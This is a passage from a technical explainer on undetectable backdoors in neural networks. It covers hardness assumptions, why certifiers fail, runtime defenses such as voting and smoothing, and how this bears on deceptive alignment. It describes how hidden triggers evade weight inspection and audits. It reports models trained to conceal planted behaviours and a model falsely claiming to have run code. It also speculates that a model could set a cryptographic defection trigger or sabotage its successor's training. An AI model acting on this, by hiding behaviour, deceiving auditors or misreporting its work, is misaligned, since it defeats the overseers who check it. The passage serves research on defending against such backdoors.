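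The mention of pairings matters for obfuscation. A pairing group is usually built from an elliptic curve with an extra operation that makes it possible to multiply two hidden numbers once. Among the obfuscation methods that Bogdanov and colleagues cite is a 2022 construction by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai, which needs three things to be true:

- A certain problem about hidden numbers in pairing groups is hard.
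- Linear equations are hard to solve when a small random share of them are wrong.
- There is a secure pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

No one has publicly confirmed that the new weakness extends to pairing groups. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm missing from its approved list isn't necessarily insecure. Valsorda takes the mention of pairings as another hint about key length, since most pairing systems also use groups of about 256 bits. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) treats the effect on pairings as an open question and notes that no public paper describes the weakness.

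*Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) repeats an unconfirmed rumor that attacking an elliptic curve with N-bit keys takes about 2^(N/3) operations instead of 2^(N/2). For 256-bit keys, that would reduce the number of operations from 2¹²⁸ to about 2⁸⁵. Even if this also applied to pairing groups, the theorem about obfuscation would still hold, because 2^(N/3) is still exponential, and 384-bit keys would restore the old level of security. The theorem would lose its support if an attack took only quasi-polynomial time, or if someone built a large quantum computer, since a polynomial-time quantum attack on these groups already exists.

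If the rumor is true of Ed25519, someone who extracted Snoogle's public key from a network could compute the private key in about 2⁸⁵ operations. Cook estimates that such an attack would cost between $10 million and $1 billion, more than most loan fraud could earn. A cautious supplier could switch to ML-DSA, the lattice-based US standard for signatures, but its shortest signatures are 19,360 bits long, compared with 512 for Ed25519, and would be even harder to hide in a loan application.

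### If one-way functions did not exist

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this is an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is just now choosing new ones. He adds that this would not be true if AI undermined every hard problem, or if we live in "Minicrypt", the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world that has one-way functions but no public-key encryption.

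Digital signatures would still exist in Minicrypt, so the signature check would still work. The cosine network and the obfuscated one would not stay hidden, because each relies on an assumption that would make public-key encryption possible, which does not exist in Minicrypt. Someone who could read the weights would be much better off than today, because the signature check is visible in them.

Inspectors would gain more if one-way functions did not exist. Oded Goldreich proved in 1990 that an efficient test could then distinguish any two efficiently generated distributions that are not statistically close. Honest training and planting a backdoor are both efficient, so a backdoor could escape inspection of the weights only if the tampered networks were statistically close to honestly trained ones, as they are in the 2026 construction.

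Without one-way functions, however, that construction would lose its purpose. The planting algorithm turns random bits into a network, and an inspector could usually work backward from the network to random bits that would have produced it, which determine a key. Since honest networks have almost the same distribution, the same method would work on most of them too, and anyone could find a vector as good as the key holder's.

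Certification would still not be easy if one-way functions did not exist. The inspector would have to know which planting algorithm to look for, and a bank that could only query its network would be no better off, because hiding a secret pattern from queries requires no hardness assumption. P might still differ from NP, in which case no efficient certifier could be both sound and complete, and some networks would have bad inputs that nobody could find efficiently. But a supplier could not produce such a network together with a bad input, because the procedure for doing so would be a one-way function. The remaining danger would be bad inputs that even the supplier doesn't know.

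### Why a theorem about growing networks says little about one network

All these assumptions are asymptotic. They describe how the running time of an attack grows with the size of the problem, so they don't determine whether an attack is practical on a customer's network, which has a fixed size. At n = 10,000, an exponential attack that takes 2^(n/1000) steps finishes in about a thousand steps, while a polynomial attack that takes n¹⁰ steps needs 10⁴⁰.

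Anthropic's quantum attack shows how far apart the two measures can be. The formula for its running time, n^(log₂ n), leaves out a constant in the exponent. If that constant were 1, attacking ML-KEM, which has n = 256, would take only 2⁶⁴ steps, a number that a large organization could run on ordinary computers. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against ML-KEM-512, so the constant must be more than 15. The attack's advantage also appears only as n grows, whereas ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and gains security by combining more blocks of that size.

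Small backdoors have the opposite problem, because an attack whose running time grows exponentially can still be practical against them. With 50 inputs and 15 first-layer units, Bogdanov and colleagues found that the LLL algorithm could not recover their secret vector unless the vector changed each unit by less than about 0.00007. A more direct attack would succeed at that size on an ordinary computer. It splits the vector's 50 entries, each +1 or −1, into two halves, lists the 2²⁵ (34 million) possible effects of each half, and looks for one effect from each list that nearly cancel each other. With 100 inputs, each list would have about 10¹⁵ entries, and with the 784 pixels of a Fashion-MNIST picture, about 10¹¹⁸. The theorem about growing networks does not establish at which of these sizes a backdoor becomes secure.

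The same uncertainty affects the cosine network. Its trigger of length 20 corresponds to a problem in 100 dimensions, while ML-KEM-512 has 512 unknowns. Matching 512 would require a trigger of length about 45, nearly half the length of a typical input in the example with 10,000 inputs. Even then, the two problems might not be equally hard.

The proofs can also give much weaker guarantees at a fixed size. Suppose a proof turns any inspector into a lattice algorithm that takes n⁶ times as long. At n = 1,000, that factor is about 2⁶⁰. If the fastest possible lattice algorithm takes 2¹²⁰ steps, the proof rules out only inspectors that need fewer than about 2⁶⁰ steps, and a large company could run more steps than that.

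## Do undetectable backdoors rule out certifying ordinary trained models?

Where the hardness assumptions hold, they limit every efficient certifier, including those not yet invented. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this as a roadblock to certifying that a network has no adversarial examples. The proof is short, but it covers fewer networks than one might expect.

### Every certifier is also a test

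Let Train be a training algorithm whose networks have some property, such as having no adversarial examples. Let Backdoor be an algorithm whose networks lack the property, and suppose that no efficient test can tell them from Train's. An efficient certifier accepts a network from Train with probability p and one from Backdoor with probability q. The certifier is itself an efficient test, so the two probabilities can differ only by a negligible amount:

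q ≥ p − negligible.

A sound certifier never accepts a backdoored network, so q is 0 and p, its chance of accepting an honest one, must be negligible. A certifier that accepts 99% of the honest networks also wrongly accepts about 99% of the backdoored ones. This holds for any certifier that runs in polynomial time, whether it computes bounds, looks for suspicious circuits or asks an AI system to study the weights.

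The argument requires that honest networks have the property, that backdoored ones lack it, and that no efficient test separates them. The known backdoors meet these conditions to different degrees:

- A supplier can add the signature check to any network, even a perfectly robust one, but it stays hidden only from queries. It therefore rules out certifying robustness by queries alone, if the permitted changes to an input leave room for a signature.
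- The obfuscated network meets all the conditions, but only if honest suppliers obfuscate their networks too.
- Honest cosine networks already have adversarial examples, so a sound certifier of robustness should reject them anyway. The argument does apply to a narrower property, that no single short vector reverses nearly every answer. Honest cosine networks with many more hidden units than inputs should have this property and backdoored ones lack it, but no efficient certifier can tell which is which.

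Conversely, if a sound and efficient certifier accepts a good share of the networks from some training algorithm, no backdoor that violates the certified property can be undetectable for that algorithm. On the CIFAR-10 network, for example, a verifier certified 66% of test images against changes of up to 2/255 in every value. Each image has 3,072 values, and an Ed25519 signature fits into the last bits of 512 of them without changing any by more than 1/255. If a supplier planted Snoogle's check in this network, every image would have a trigger within the permitted change, so a sound verifier could not certify any of them. With the honest network, the verifier would fail to certify ten random images in a row only about once in 50,000 attempts, so the customer would soon notice the backdoor.

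### Ways around the argument

A certifier can stay sound by rejecting honest and backdoored networks alike. This is a serious problem for a bank that wants to keep its cosine network, but a developer can often change the training procedure so that honest networks come with proofs. For example, networks built only from operations that cannot increase distances have certificates that hold regardless of who chose the weights, though these networks are less accurate.

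The bank can also use information about how the supplier made the network. If the bank supplies the random numbers for the cosine network and can confirm that the supplier used them, the supplier cannot plant that backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such checks suit a supplier who only sells computing power. The checks are much harder to apply when the bank also relies on the supplier's expertise, because the supplier then designs the training procedure.

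The bank could also accept a weaker guarantee, such as a certificate that the network fails on at most one in a billion ordinary applications. Backdoored networks meet this standard too, so certifying them would be correct, but Snoogle's customers could still use the backdoor to get loans. Randomized smoothing weakens the guarantee in a different way. It certifies a noisy version of the network rather than the one the supplier wrote, so it can issue certificates from queries alone, which makes it a candidate for a runtime defense. A separate filter around an untrusted model does not avoid the problem in general, since *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that filtering can also be computationally intractable.

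### Bad inputs that honest networks also contain

The argument fails for the 2026 backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues because the honest networks also lack the property. Suppose the property is that no two different inputs with values in the permitted range produce almost the same output. Honest networks almost always have pairs of inputs that do, so a sound certifier has to reject these networks, and the rejection is correct.

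Statistical closeness alone implies that almost all honest networks also have a vector that barely changes the first layer. A test that tried every candidate vector would find one in every backdoored network. It must also find one in almost as many honest networks, because even a test with unlimited time can distinguish the two kinds of network with only a small advantage. This argument doesn't apply to the cosine network, because computational indistinguishability doesn't limit tests that take this long.

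The simplest case, with one first-layer unit, shows why such vectors can exist without anyone being able to find them. Finding one means dividing a list of n random numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums. A list of 100 numbers can be divided in about 10³⁰ ways, and the best division leaves a difference of around 10⁻²⁹. Bogdanov and colleagues cite a 1982 method by Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp as the best known efficient method. The difference it leaves shrinks roughly as n^(−log n), up to a constant in the exponent, while the smallest possible difference shrinks roughly as 2⁻ⁿ. If lattice problems are hard enough, no efficient method can close most of this gap.

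For networks like these, it is pointless to ask a certifier whether bad inputs exist. The useful question is who can find them.

### Robustness against efficient adversaries

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, define this kind of robustness through the game in which an adversary controls only the inputs. After a challenger has trained a classifier f, the attacker receives a random input x with correct label y, may query f, and wins by finding an x′ in the permitted set B(x) that f gets wrong. The usual definition of robustness limits

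Pr[there exists an x′ in B(x) with f(x′) ≠ y].

Robustness against efficient adversaries limits only

Pr[A finds an x′ in B(x) with f(x′) ≠ y]

for every polynomial-time attacker A.

If a fixed network has a bad input, some very short program prints that input, even if nobody knows which program it is. Such a network can therefore never be safe from every efficient attacker. The definition avoids this problem by fixing the attacker before the challenger trains the network, so it describes a way of producing networks rather than one particular network.

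In the 2026 construction, an honest trainer and a dishonest one could in principle deliver exactly the same weights. The honest trainer's customer would be safe because nobody would know a bad pair of inputs, but the dishonest trainer would know one, so their customer would not be safe. A certifier that looks only at the weights must give both networks the same verdict. To distinguish the two cases, it needs evidence about how the trainer produced the weights.

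Garg and colleagues proved that a network can be robust against efficient attackers but not against attackers with unlimited time. In the bank example, suppose a trusted agency signs every loan application and the network processes only applications with valid signatures. An attacker who alters the applicant's income then needs a new signature, which no efficient attacker can forge. The signatures are short enough that replacing one counts as a small change, so an attacker with unlimited time could alter the income and try every possible signature. If the original network errs on 1% of applications and has adversarial examples near 90% of them, efficient attackers succeed about 1% of the time and unlimited ones at least 90% of the time.

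In the full construction, every input carries its own public key, so that a learner needs only the training examples. An error-correcting code protects the key, so a small change to the input cannot replace it with one the attacker controls. Garg and colleagues also give an example in which the classifier must always answer. Efficient attackers almost never succeed against it, while attackers with unlimited computation succeed about half the time.

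Signatures protect only against changes made after signing. An applicant who lies to the agency still gets a valid signature, and a camera that signs its photographs would sign a picture of a stop sign with a misleading sticker on it. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can help with practical tasks such as recognizing images.

Some computational hardness is unavoidable. Garg and colleagues studied classifiers on data that an efficient program can generate. They proved that if efficient attackers do worse than computationally unlimited ones against some such classifier, then an efficient program can generate logic formulas that are almost always satisfiable, but whose satisfying assignments no efficient algorithm can find.

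Limits on computation can also work against the defender. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known classifier has adversarial examples:

- No robust classifier exists.
- Learning one would take too much data.
- The data suffice, but the computation is infeasible.
- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

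They think a lack of data is unlikely to be the reason. If a finite set of candidates contains a robust classifier, the number of examples needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles the examples needed. However, the search may take exponential time.

To show that learning a robust rule can be computationally infeasible, they construct a task in which the two classes are far apart in a few hidden directions and the data look almost Gaussian otherwise. A simple linear rule labels ordinary inputs correctly, but it is not robust. Any algorithm that uses the data only through averages needs exponentially many steps to learn a robust rule. Most learning algorithms, including standard gradient descent, use the data this way. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random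 Generators*, extended the result to all efficient algorithms, under a standard cryptographic assumption. In their task, the robust classifier tolerates changes about as large as the inputs.

On a task like this, every efficient training algorithm produces vulnerable networks, so a sound certifier of robustness could not certify any of them, even without a saboteur. But both tasks are artificial. People recognize images fairly robustly, which suggests that robust image classifiers exist, though not that training can find them efficiently.

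### From sabotage to deceptive alignment

A developer who trains a model in-house has no Snoogle to worry about. The comparable worry is deceptive alignment, and the Alignment Research Center relates the two as follows:

| Planted backdoor | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original network | Robustly aligned model |
| Backdoored network | Deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger | Defection trigger, such as a clue that training is over |
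| Saboteur | The training process |

The last row is the weakest part of the analogy because treating training as a saboteur is a worst-case assumption. The Center acknowledges that an adversary without limits always wins, and that any particular limit may be unrealistic. The theorems show that some networks contain backdoors that no efficient test can detect, but not that ordinary training ever produces such a network.

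Gradient descent adjusts weights to lower a loss, and an ordinary loss does not reward hiding a computation from inspectors. The Center thinks training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated programs in its own proofs. It finds a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible, because researchers still cannot follow most of what happens inside a trained network.

A capable model might not need gradient descent to build a cryptographic trigger for it. It could decide to misbehave only after seeing the prime factors of some well-known 600-digit number that nobody has factored. It could check the factors with a line of code, but a tester could not produce them. Random testing would be no more likely to set off this trigger than Snoogle's signature check. Someone who could read the weights could still see the plan, just as anyone who opens the network can see the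 signature check. Hiding the plan from them would require an obfuscated network. A model that helped write the training code for its successor could try to arrange that, and would then be a saboteur in the original sense.

The trigger is random in the Center's formal game, but a deceptive model would choose when to defect by reasoning about its situation. The Center therefore doubts that defenses relying on a random trigger would work against deceptive alignment.

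A developer knows more than the defender in this analogy. In the Alignment Research Center's proof, the saboteur uses a secret key, and the defender could easily detect the backdoor if they had it. A developer has the full history of an honest training run, including the data, the random numbers and the intermediate versions of the model. In a 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of the Center suggested studying the training data and the model during training to see when a backdoor appears. The same information might also improve estimates of rare failures. However, even with the full history, there may be no efficient way to find a deceptive plan in it.

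### Do trained networks resemble obfuscated ones?

The opposing view is that training produces structured networks, in which hidden behavior leaves traces that an inspector can find. Most of the evidence for this view comes from models in which researchers planted the behavior through ordinary training.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found that language models with backdoors tend to memorize the poisoned examples, and that their attention and output patterns change distinctively when the trigger is present. Their scanner extracts memorized text and searches it for triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high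 as 21% at 95% confidence. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to look for hidden behavior without knowing the behavior or its trigger. A clean public model is trained to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's ordinary computations but not the hidden ones. An inspector then examines new prompts on which the two models disagree.

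One of the suspect models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested quoted Voldemort whenever a user praised Harry Potter effusively. On one measure, the disagreement on such prompts was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and on prompts that nearly matched the trigger it was 3.7 standard deviations above. The result for near misses matters most, because an inspector who does not know the trigger is much more likely to try something close to it than the trigger itself. Near misses would not help an inspector find a cryptographic trigger, because a signature with one wrong bit fails just as a random string does. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained suspects to keep their activations close to the public model's, and found that this could not suppress the disagreement without weakening the backdoor.

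Researchers can learn more about a backdoor when they already know its trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into simpler features, and found separate features for detecting the trigger, passing the signal on and tracking the new language. Removing some of these features suppressed the switch, but an obfuscated program should not separate so cleanly into parts with distinct roles.

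But even when a backdoor has structure, an inspector may look in the wrong place. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model that switches from English to French when given a nine-token Latin trigger, which was planted during its initial training. Through most of the later layers, tools that use the activations to identify the language still identified it as English. The signal traveled in directions that these tools do not measure, so a search for French inside the network would have missed it.

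Behavior that nobody planted is closer to deceptive alignment than a planted backdoor is. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) retrains a small random share of a model's weights on blatant examples of a suspected behavior. A model that already has the behavior should start showing it more easily than one that has to learn it.

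Kane and colleagues first planted five behaviors, such as flattery and leaving out risks, that appear only when the model is told that nobody will review its answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack could not distinguish these models from controls, but retraining 5% of the weights distinguished each of the five models from its control. They then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that cause this, but none that make the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When they retrained 5% of the adjustable weights, false claims of having run code reached 64% of the level that full retraining produced, while the other two behaviors stayed at 0%.

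With this method, the auditor must guess the behavior but not the trigger, so an unguessable trigger alone would not defeat it. Kane and colleagues caution that they did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. False claims about code are also much simpler than a plan to deceive, and the model had no apparent reason to hide them from an audit.

All these methods are efficient tests, so under the hardness assumptions none of them could reliably detect a backdoor in a cosine network or an obfuscated one. Their successes are evidence about what ordinary training does, which is what matters for a model that nobody sabotaged, but they don't protect a bank from a supplier who can use cryptography to hide a backdoor.

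A larger comparison gives less support to the view that networks are readable. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in 56 models and trained the models not to disclose them. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to generate varied texts for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine or alter the network's internal activations helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best prompting tools.

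If hidden behavior were easy to read from a network's internals, those tools should have outperformed the others. Part of the problem may be the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a weak model by current standards. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to use evidence that a tool had already uncovered.

The results also depended on how a model had learned its behavior. When models had learned from documents describing the behavior, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs, even after the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. When models had learned from demonstrations and then received that stronger training, most of the advantage over ordinary chat disappeared. Ordinary training may not push a model to hide anything, but developers can create that pressure by accident if they keep retraining a model until their detectors stop finding problems.

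## Can a backdoor be neutralized without first being found?

A backdoor does nothing until someone sends the network a trigger, so a bank that cannot tell whether its network has a backdoor can still protect itself as each application arrives. It can try to recognize triggered inputs, or compute its answers in a way that a trigger cannot influence. The hardness results about inspecting weights do not rule this out, because an inspector never sees a trigger, while a runtime defense receives the suspicious input.

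### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues study the first option with a game about a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
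4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger x*. The defender has to tell which.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw more inputs from D. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

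In the bank example, Snoogle first settles on an honest network, then learns which applicant will pay, and then rewrites the network to change the decision on that application. The game does not cover the profile-cleaning service, because a cleaned application contains a signature that would practically never occur in a random draw from D.

An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they disagree. Either function could then pass for the original. The attacker also has too much power if it sees a random trigger before choosing f, as an example from Christiano and colleagues shows. Suppose each function in F outputs 1 on a single 40-bit string and 0 on all others, and all strings are equally likely. An attacker who already knows x* chooses the f that outputs 1 only on x*, and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other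 random string. The two functions disagree on just two strings out of about a trillion. Whether the defender receives f or f*, it sees a function that outputs 1 on one random string, together with an unrelated random string, so it can only guess which function it has.

Under the actual rules, the attacker has to choose f before the trigger is drawn at random. f almost certainly outputs 0 on that trigger, so f* has to output 1 on it. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function it is given outputs 1 on the input it is given. If it were given f and a random input, this would happen about once in a trillion games.

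### Relearn, repeat and vote

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the lowest achievable failure probability grows in proportion to dε, where d is the VC dimension of F, up to 50%, the failure rate of random guessing. Defense is therefore nearly certain to work if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The winning strategy adapts the vote that Hanneke and colleagues used against poisoned data. The defender tries to predict what the original function would answer on the given input:

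- Draw a batch of m − 1 inputs from D and label them with the function received.
- Predict the label of the given input from this batch alone, using a learning algorithm that errs with probability at most d/m.
- Repeat with fresh batches and take a majority vote.
- Reject if the majority disagrees with the function's own answer.

The batches must be small enough that most contain no input on which f and f* disagree, but large enough for the learner to be accurate. Christiano and colleagues set m at about 1/(5ε). With d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, each batch has 200,000 examples and at most a 20% chance of containing an altered answer, and the learner errs on at most 0.5% of inputs.

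If the defender has the honest function, the vote goes wrong only if at least half the predictions are wrong. Since at most 0.5% are wrong on average, this happens at most 1% of the time. If the defender has the backdoored function, a wrong majority requires that at least a quarter of the batches contain altered answers, or that the learner would have erred on at least a quarter of them even with the original labels. The expected share of batches with altered answers is at most a fifth, so the first condition becomes very unlikely with enough batches, and with 2,000 its probability is below one in 20,000. The second happens at most 2% of the time. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall failure probability is at most about 1.5%, which is 15dε.

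The last step requires the trigger to be random. The learner's error rate is an average over inputs from D, so it applies to x* only because x* was drawn from D independently of f. An attacker who could choose x* would pick an input on which the learner does badly.

No strategy can do much better. Take d inputs that F can label in every possible way. The attacker gives d − 1 of them probability ε each, puts the remaining probability on the last one, and labels the d − 1 rare inputs at random. To plant the backdoor, the attacker flips the label of x* alone. The defender sees random labels either way and has to guess whenever one of the rare inputs comes up, so the failure probability is at least (d − 1)ε/2. For d = 1,000, the two bounds are:

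| Altered fraction ε | The vote fails at most | Every strategy fails at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 15% | 0.5% |
| 10⁻⁴ | no guarantee (the formula gives 150%) | 5% |

The guarantee for the vote is better than guessing only if ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, is below 1/(30d), where d is the VC dimension. For a network with 13 billion weights and a VC dimension of about 13 billion, the backdoor would have to affect fewer than one input in 390 billion. A rarer backdoor is easier to defend against, because the defender can relearn the original function from larger batches without also learning the backdoor.

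### When the defender has to be fast

The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time strategy can reach any desired confidence, provided ε is small enough (below one over some polynomial). Every class that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn accurately from random examples, whatever their distribution, is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm in the vote.

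Some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn. Suppose F contains 2ⁿ functions, each with random outputs on all n-bit inputs. Seeing some of a function's outputs helps little in predicting the rest. But any two functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find an f* close to f, and the defender can accept everything. Now let each function also have one exceptional input, written openly in its description. The attacker can then plant a backdoor, but the defender only has to check whether the given input is the exception. The proof assumes that the functions have access to a shared source of random outputs. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions, which an ordinary computer can evaluate, would also work.

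The class of polynomial-size logic circuits, which is about as expressive as neural networks, is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function, whose key K determines a random-looking output for every input. Anyone who holds K can "puncture" it at an input x* to produce a new key that still gives every other output but no hint about the output for x*.

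The attacker's original function f is an obfuscated program containing K. The backdoored f* is an obfuscated program containing the punctured key and, for x* only, the opposite of the original answer. The proof turns one of the defender's two possible views into the other in three steps:

1. Start with f and a fresh random input, and replace the input with x*. This changes nothing, because x* is also a random input that has no connection to f.
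2. Replace f with an obfuscated program that contains the punctured key and the original answer for x*. It behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation hides the change.
3. Replace the original answer for x* with its opposite. Without the full key, the original answer looks like a random bit, and so does its opposite. The result is f* with x*.

No efficient algorithm can detect any of these steps, so a polynomial-time defender does only negligibly better than guessing, even with both the trigger and the entire program. The obstacle is purely computational, since a defender with unlimited time would almost always win here, where f and f* disagree on one input in 2ⁿ and d grows only polynomially.

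The result may not need obfuscation. The Alignment Research Center notes that a "private" puncturable pseudorandom function might be enough.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison training data cannot exploit this obstacle. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs are triggers, and the rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. Anyone with enough examples labeled by the rule could run the same training and use the resulting model to recognize triggers. The attacker's training procedure is therefore also a method for learning the rule, so poisoning can install only a rule that a defender could learn from as many labeled examples as the attacker used.

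Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance. To use this method, the defender needs examples of triggers, which might come from adversarial testing or from an investigation after an attack. The theorem also does not cover a supplier who writes the weights, tampers with the random numbers, or tailors the training inputs to a secret key.

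### Checking how the answer came about

For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a defense that needs no learning. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and follows the branch for that bit's value until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after reading k different bits receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. The defender runs the tree once on the input and rejects it if the leaf is too deep.

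Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in the original tree and at depth k* in the backdoored one. Every input that matches the trigger on the bits tested along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on at least a 2^−(k + k*) fraction of inputs. If ε is 10⁻¹⁰, k + k* must be at least 34.

A tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most 1,000/2¹⁷, or 0.8%, of random inputs to leaves at depth 17 or more. The trigger is random relative to the original tree, so k is almost always 16 or less, and k* is then at least 18. A defender who rejects every input that reaches depth 17 therefore errs less than 1% of the time with either tree.

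This takes no longer than running the tree, whereas any learning algorithm would need many examples. But the proof requires the input bits to be independent, and the bits in a real loan application are not.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defense mechanistic because it uses the way the function computes its answer. One might try the same on Boolean formulas, which combine input bits with "and", "or" and "not", by checking whether any gate (a single such operation) receives an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a counterexample. With four input bits, it is the formula

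(((x₁ or (x₄ and x₂)) and x₂) or (x₄ and x₃)) and x₃.

This simplifies to "(x₁ and x₂ and x₃) or (x₃ and x₄)", which differs from the plain formula "x₃ and x₄" only when the first three bits are 1 and the last is 0. The longer versions, with n bits, also differ from the plain formula on a single input. Yet every gate in them receives each possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so no gate receives an unusual combination when the trigger arrives. Simplifying them produces a part that requires the first n − 1 bits to be 1, which would stand out because it is almost never true. A defense might therefore have to rewrite the formula first.

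The main question Christiano and colleagues leave open is whether polynomial-size formulas are efficiently defendable. These formulas are equivalent to circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Polynomial-time algorithms cannot learn them if finding cube roots modulo a product of two large primes is hard. If they are defendable, they would be the first natural class known to be efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. If they are not, the impossibility result would extend to much simpler functions than general circuits. The question appears to remain open as of December 2026.

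### From a random trigger to a deceptive model

The theorem about voting at first seems to be good news for detecting deceptive alignment. The Alignment Research Center argues that ε should be small compared with 1/d for deceptive alignment. The number of training examples is roughly proportional to the number of weights, and so to d. If the deceptive model differed from an aligned one on a larger fraction of inputs, the difference would show up repeatedly during training, and training would remove it.

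The vote would probably fail anyway, because a deceptive model's trigger is not chosen at random, so fresh batches may not miss it. The Center also points out that training new models from scratch may repeat whatever made the first one deceptive. If most of the relearned models also defect on the given input, the vote matches the suspect model's output and the defender accepts the input.

An alternative strategy stays closer to the suspect model. The defender draws one random function h from F, with a probability proportional to

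P(h) × e^(−m × distance(h, g)),

where g is the function received, P(h) is a probability fixed in advance, and the distance is the fraction of inputs on which h and g disagree. The defender accepts if h and g agree on the given input. Because f and f* are within ε of each other, replacing one with the other changes the probability of drawing any h by a factor of at most e^(2mε). With m = 1/ε, this factor is about 7.4. An answer that is very unlikely when the draw centers on f therefore stays unlikely when it centers on f*. With a suitable P, the failure probability is larger than that of the vote only by a logarithmic factor.

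Christiano and colleagues think this strategy is more promising for real backdoors because it takes a single draw and a developer could approximate it by adding random noise to the model's weights. But it still requires honest behavior to be more typical than deceptive behavior among similar models. The Center worries that deceptive behavior may be more typical, because reasoning about how to achieve a goal is a general strategy that many such methods might favor.

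The Center is more hopeful about mechanistic defenses. The part of a deceptive model that infers that training is over should be active when the model defects and inactive on most other inputs, much as the trigger in a decision tree reaches an unusually deep leaf. But researchers have few examples of such defenses beyond decision trees. The Center also suggests changing the game to resemble deceptive alignment more closely. The attacker could choose any trigger that meets some condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or the defender could see a record of the attacker's computation, as a developer can observe training.

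### Averaging over noisy copies

The 2022 paper that introduced Snoogle also proposes a defense against small triggers, based on randomized smoothing. The bank averages the network's scores over the noisy copies instead of taking the most common label. The scores must lie between −1 and 1. If the noise has standard deviation σ and an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the average changes by at most about 3.84r/σ, even if someone chose the weights maliciously.

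Smoothing can reduce accuracy. If the correct score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and inputs with n numbers are spread evenly over some region, smoothing raises the average error by at most 2Lσ√n. For n = 10,000, L = 0.001 and σ = 1, that is 0.2. In return, a trigger of length 0.065 can change the score by at most 0.25. The bank can check the smoothed network's accuracy on its own data.

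The noise has to be much larger than the trigger. The cosine network's trigger had a length of up to 20, and the same protection would require σ to be about 308. The bound on the added error would then be about 60, which is meaningless for scores between −1 and 1. Less noise might give no protection, because the cosine trigger reverses the answer on nearly every input, including the noisy copies, and so reverses their average too.

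A supplier who expects smoothing can keep Snoogle's signature check working. Noise that changes a single bit of a signature makes it invalid, but an error-correcting code lets the check recognize the signature in the noisy copies, as long as the trigger is much larger than the noise. Smoothing therefore protects the bank only if something else, such as a person reading the application, would catch large changes.

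An attacker may not need a trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a supplier who wants to harm one particular applicant can corrupt the network's answers on every input near that person's application. The noisy copies of the application then all get wrong answers, so their average is wrong too. Random applications almost never fall in that small region, so the network's measured accuracy hardly changes. The smoothing guarantee still holds, but it only ensures that similar applications get similar scores, which in this case are all wrong.

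### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

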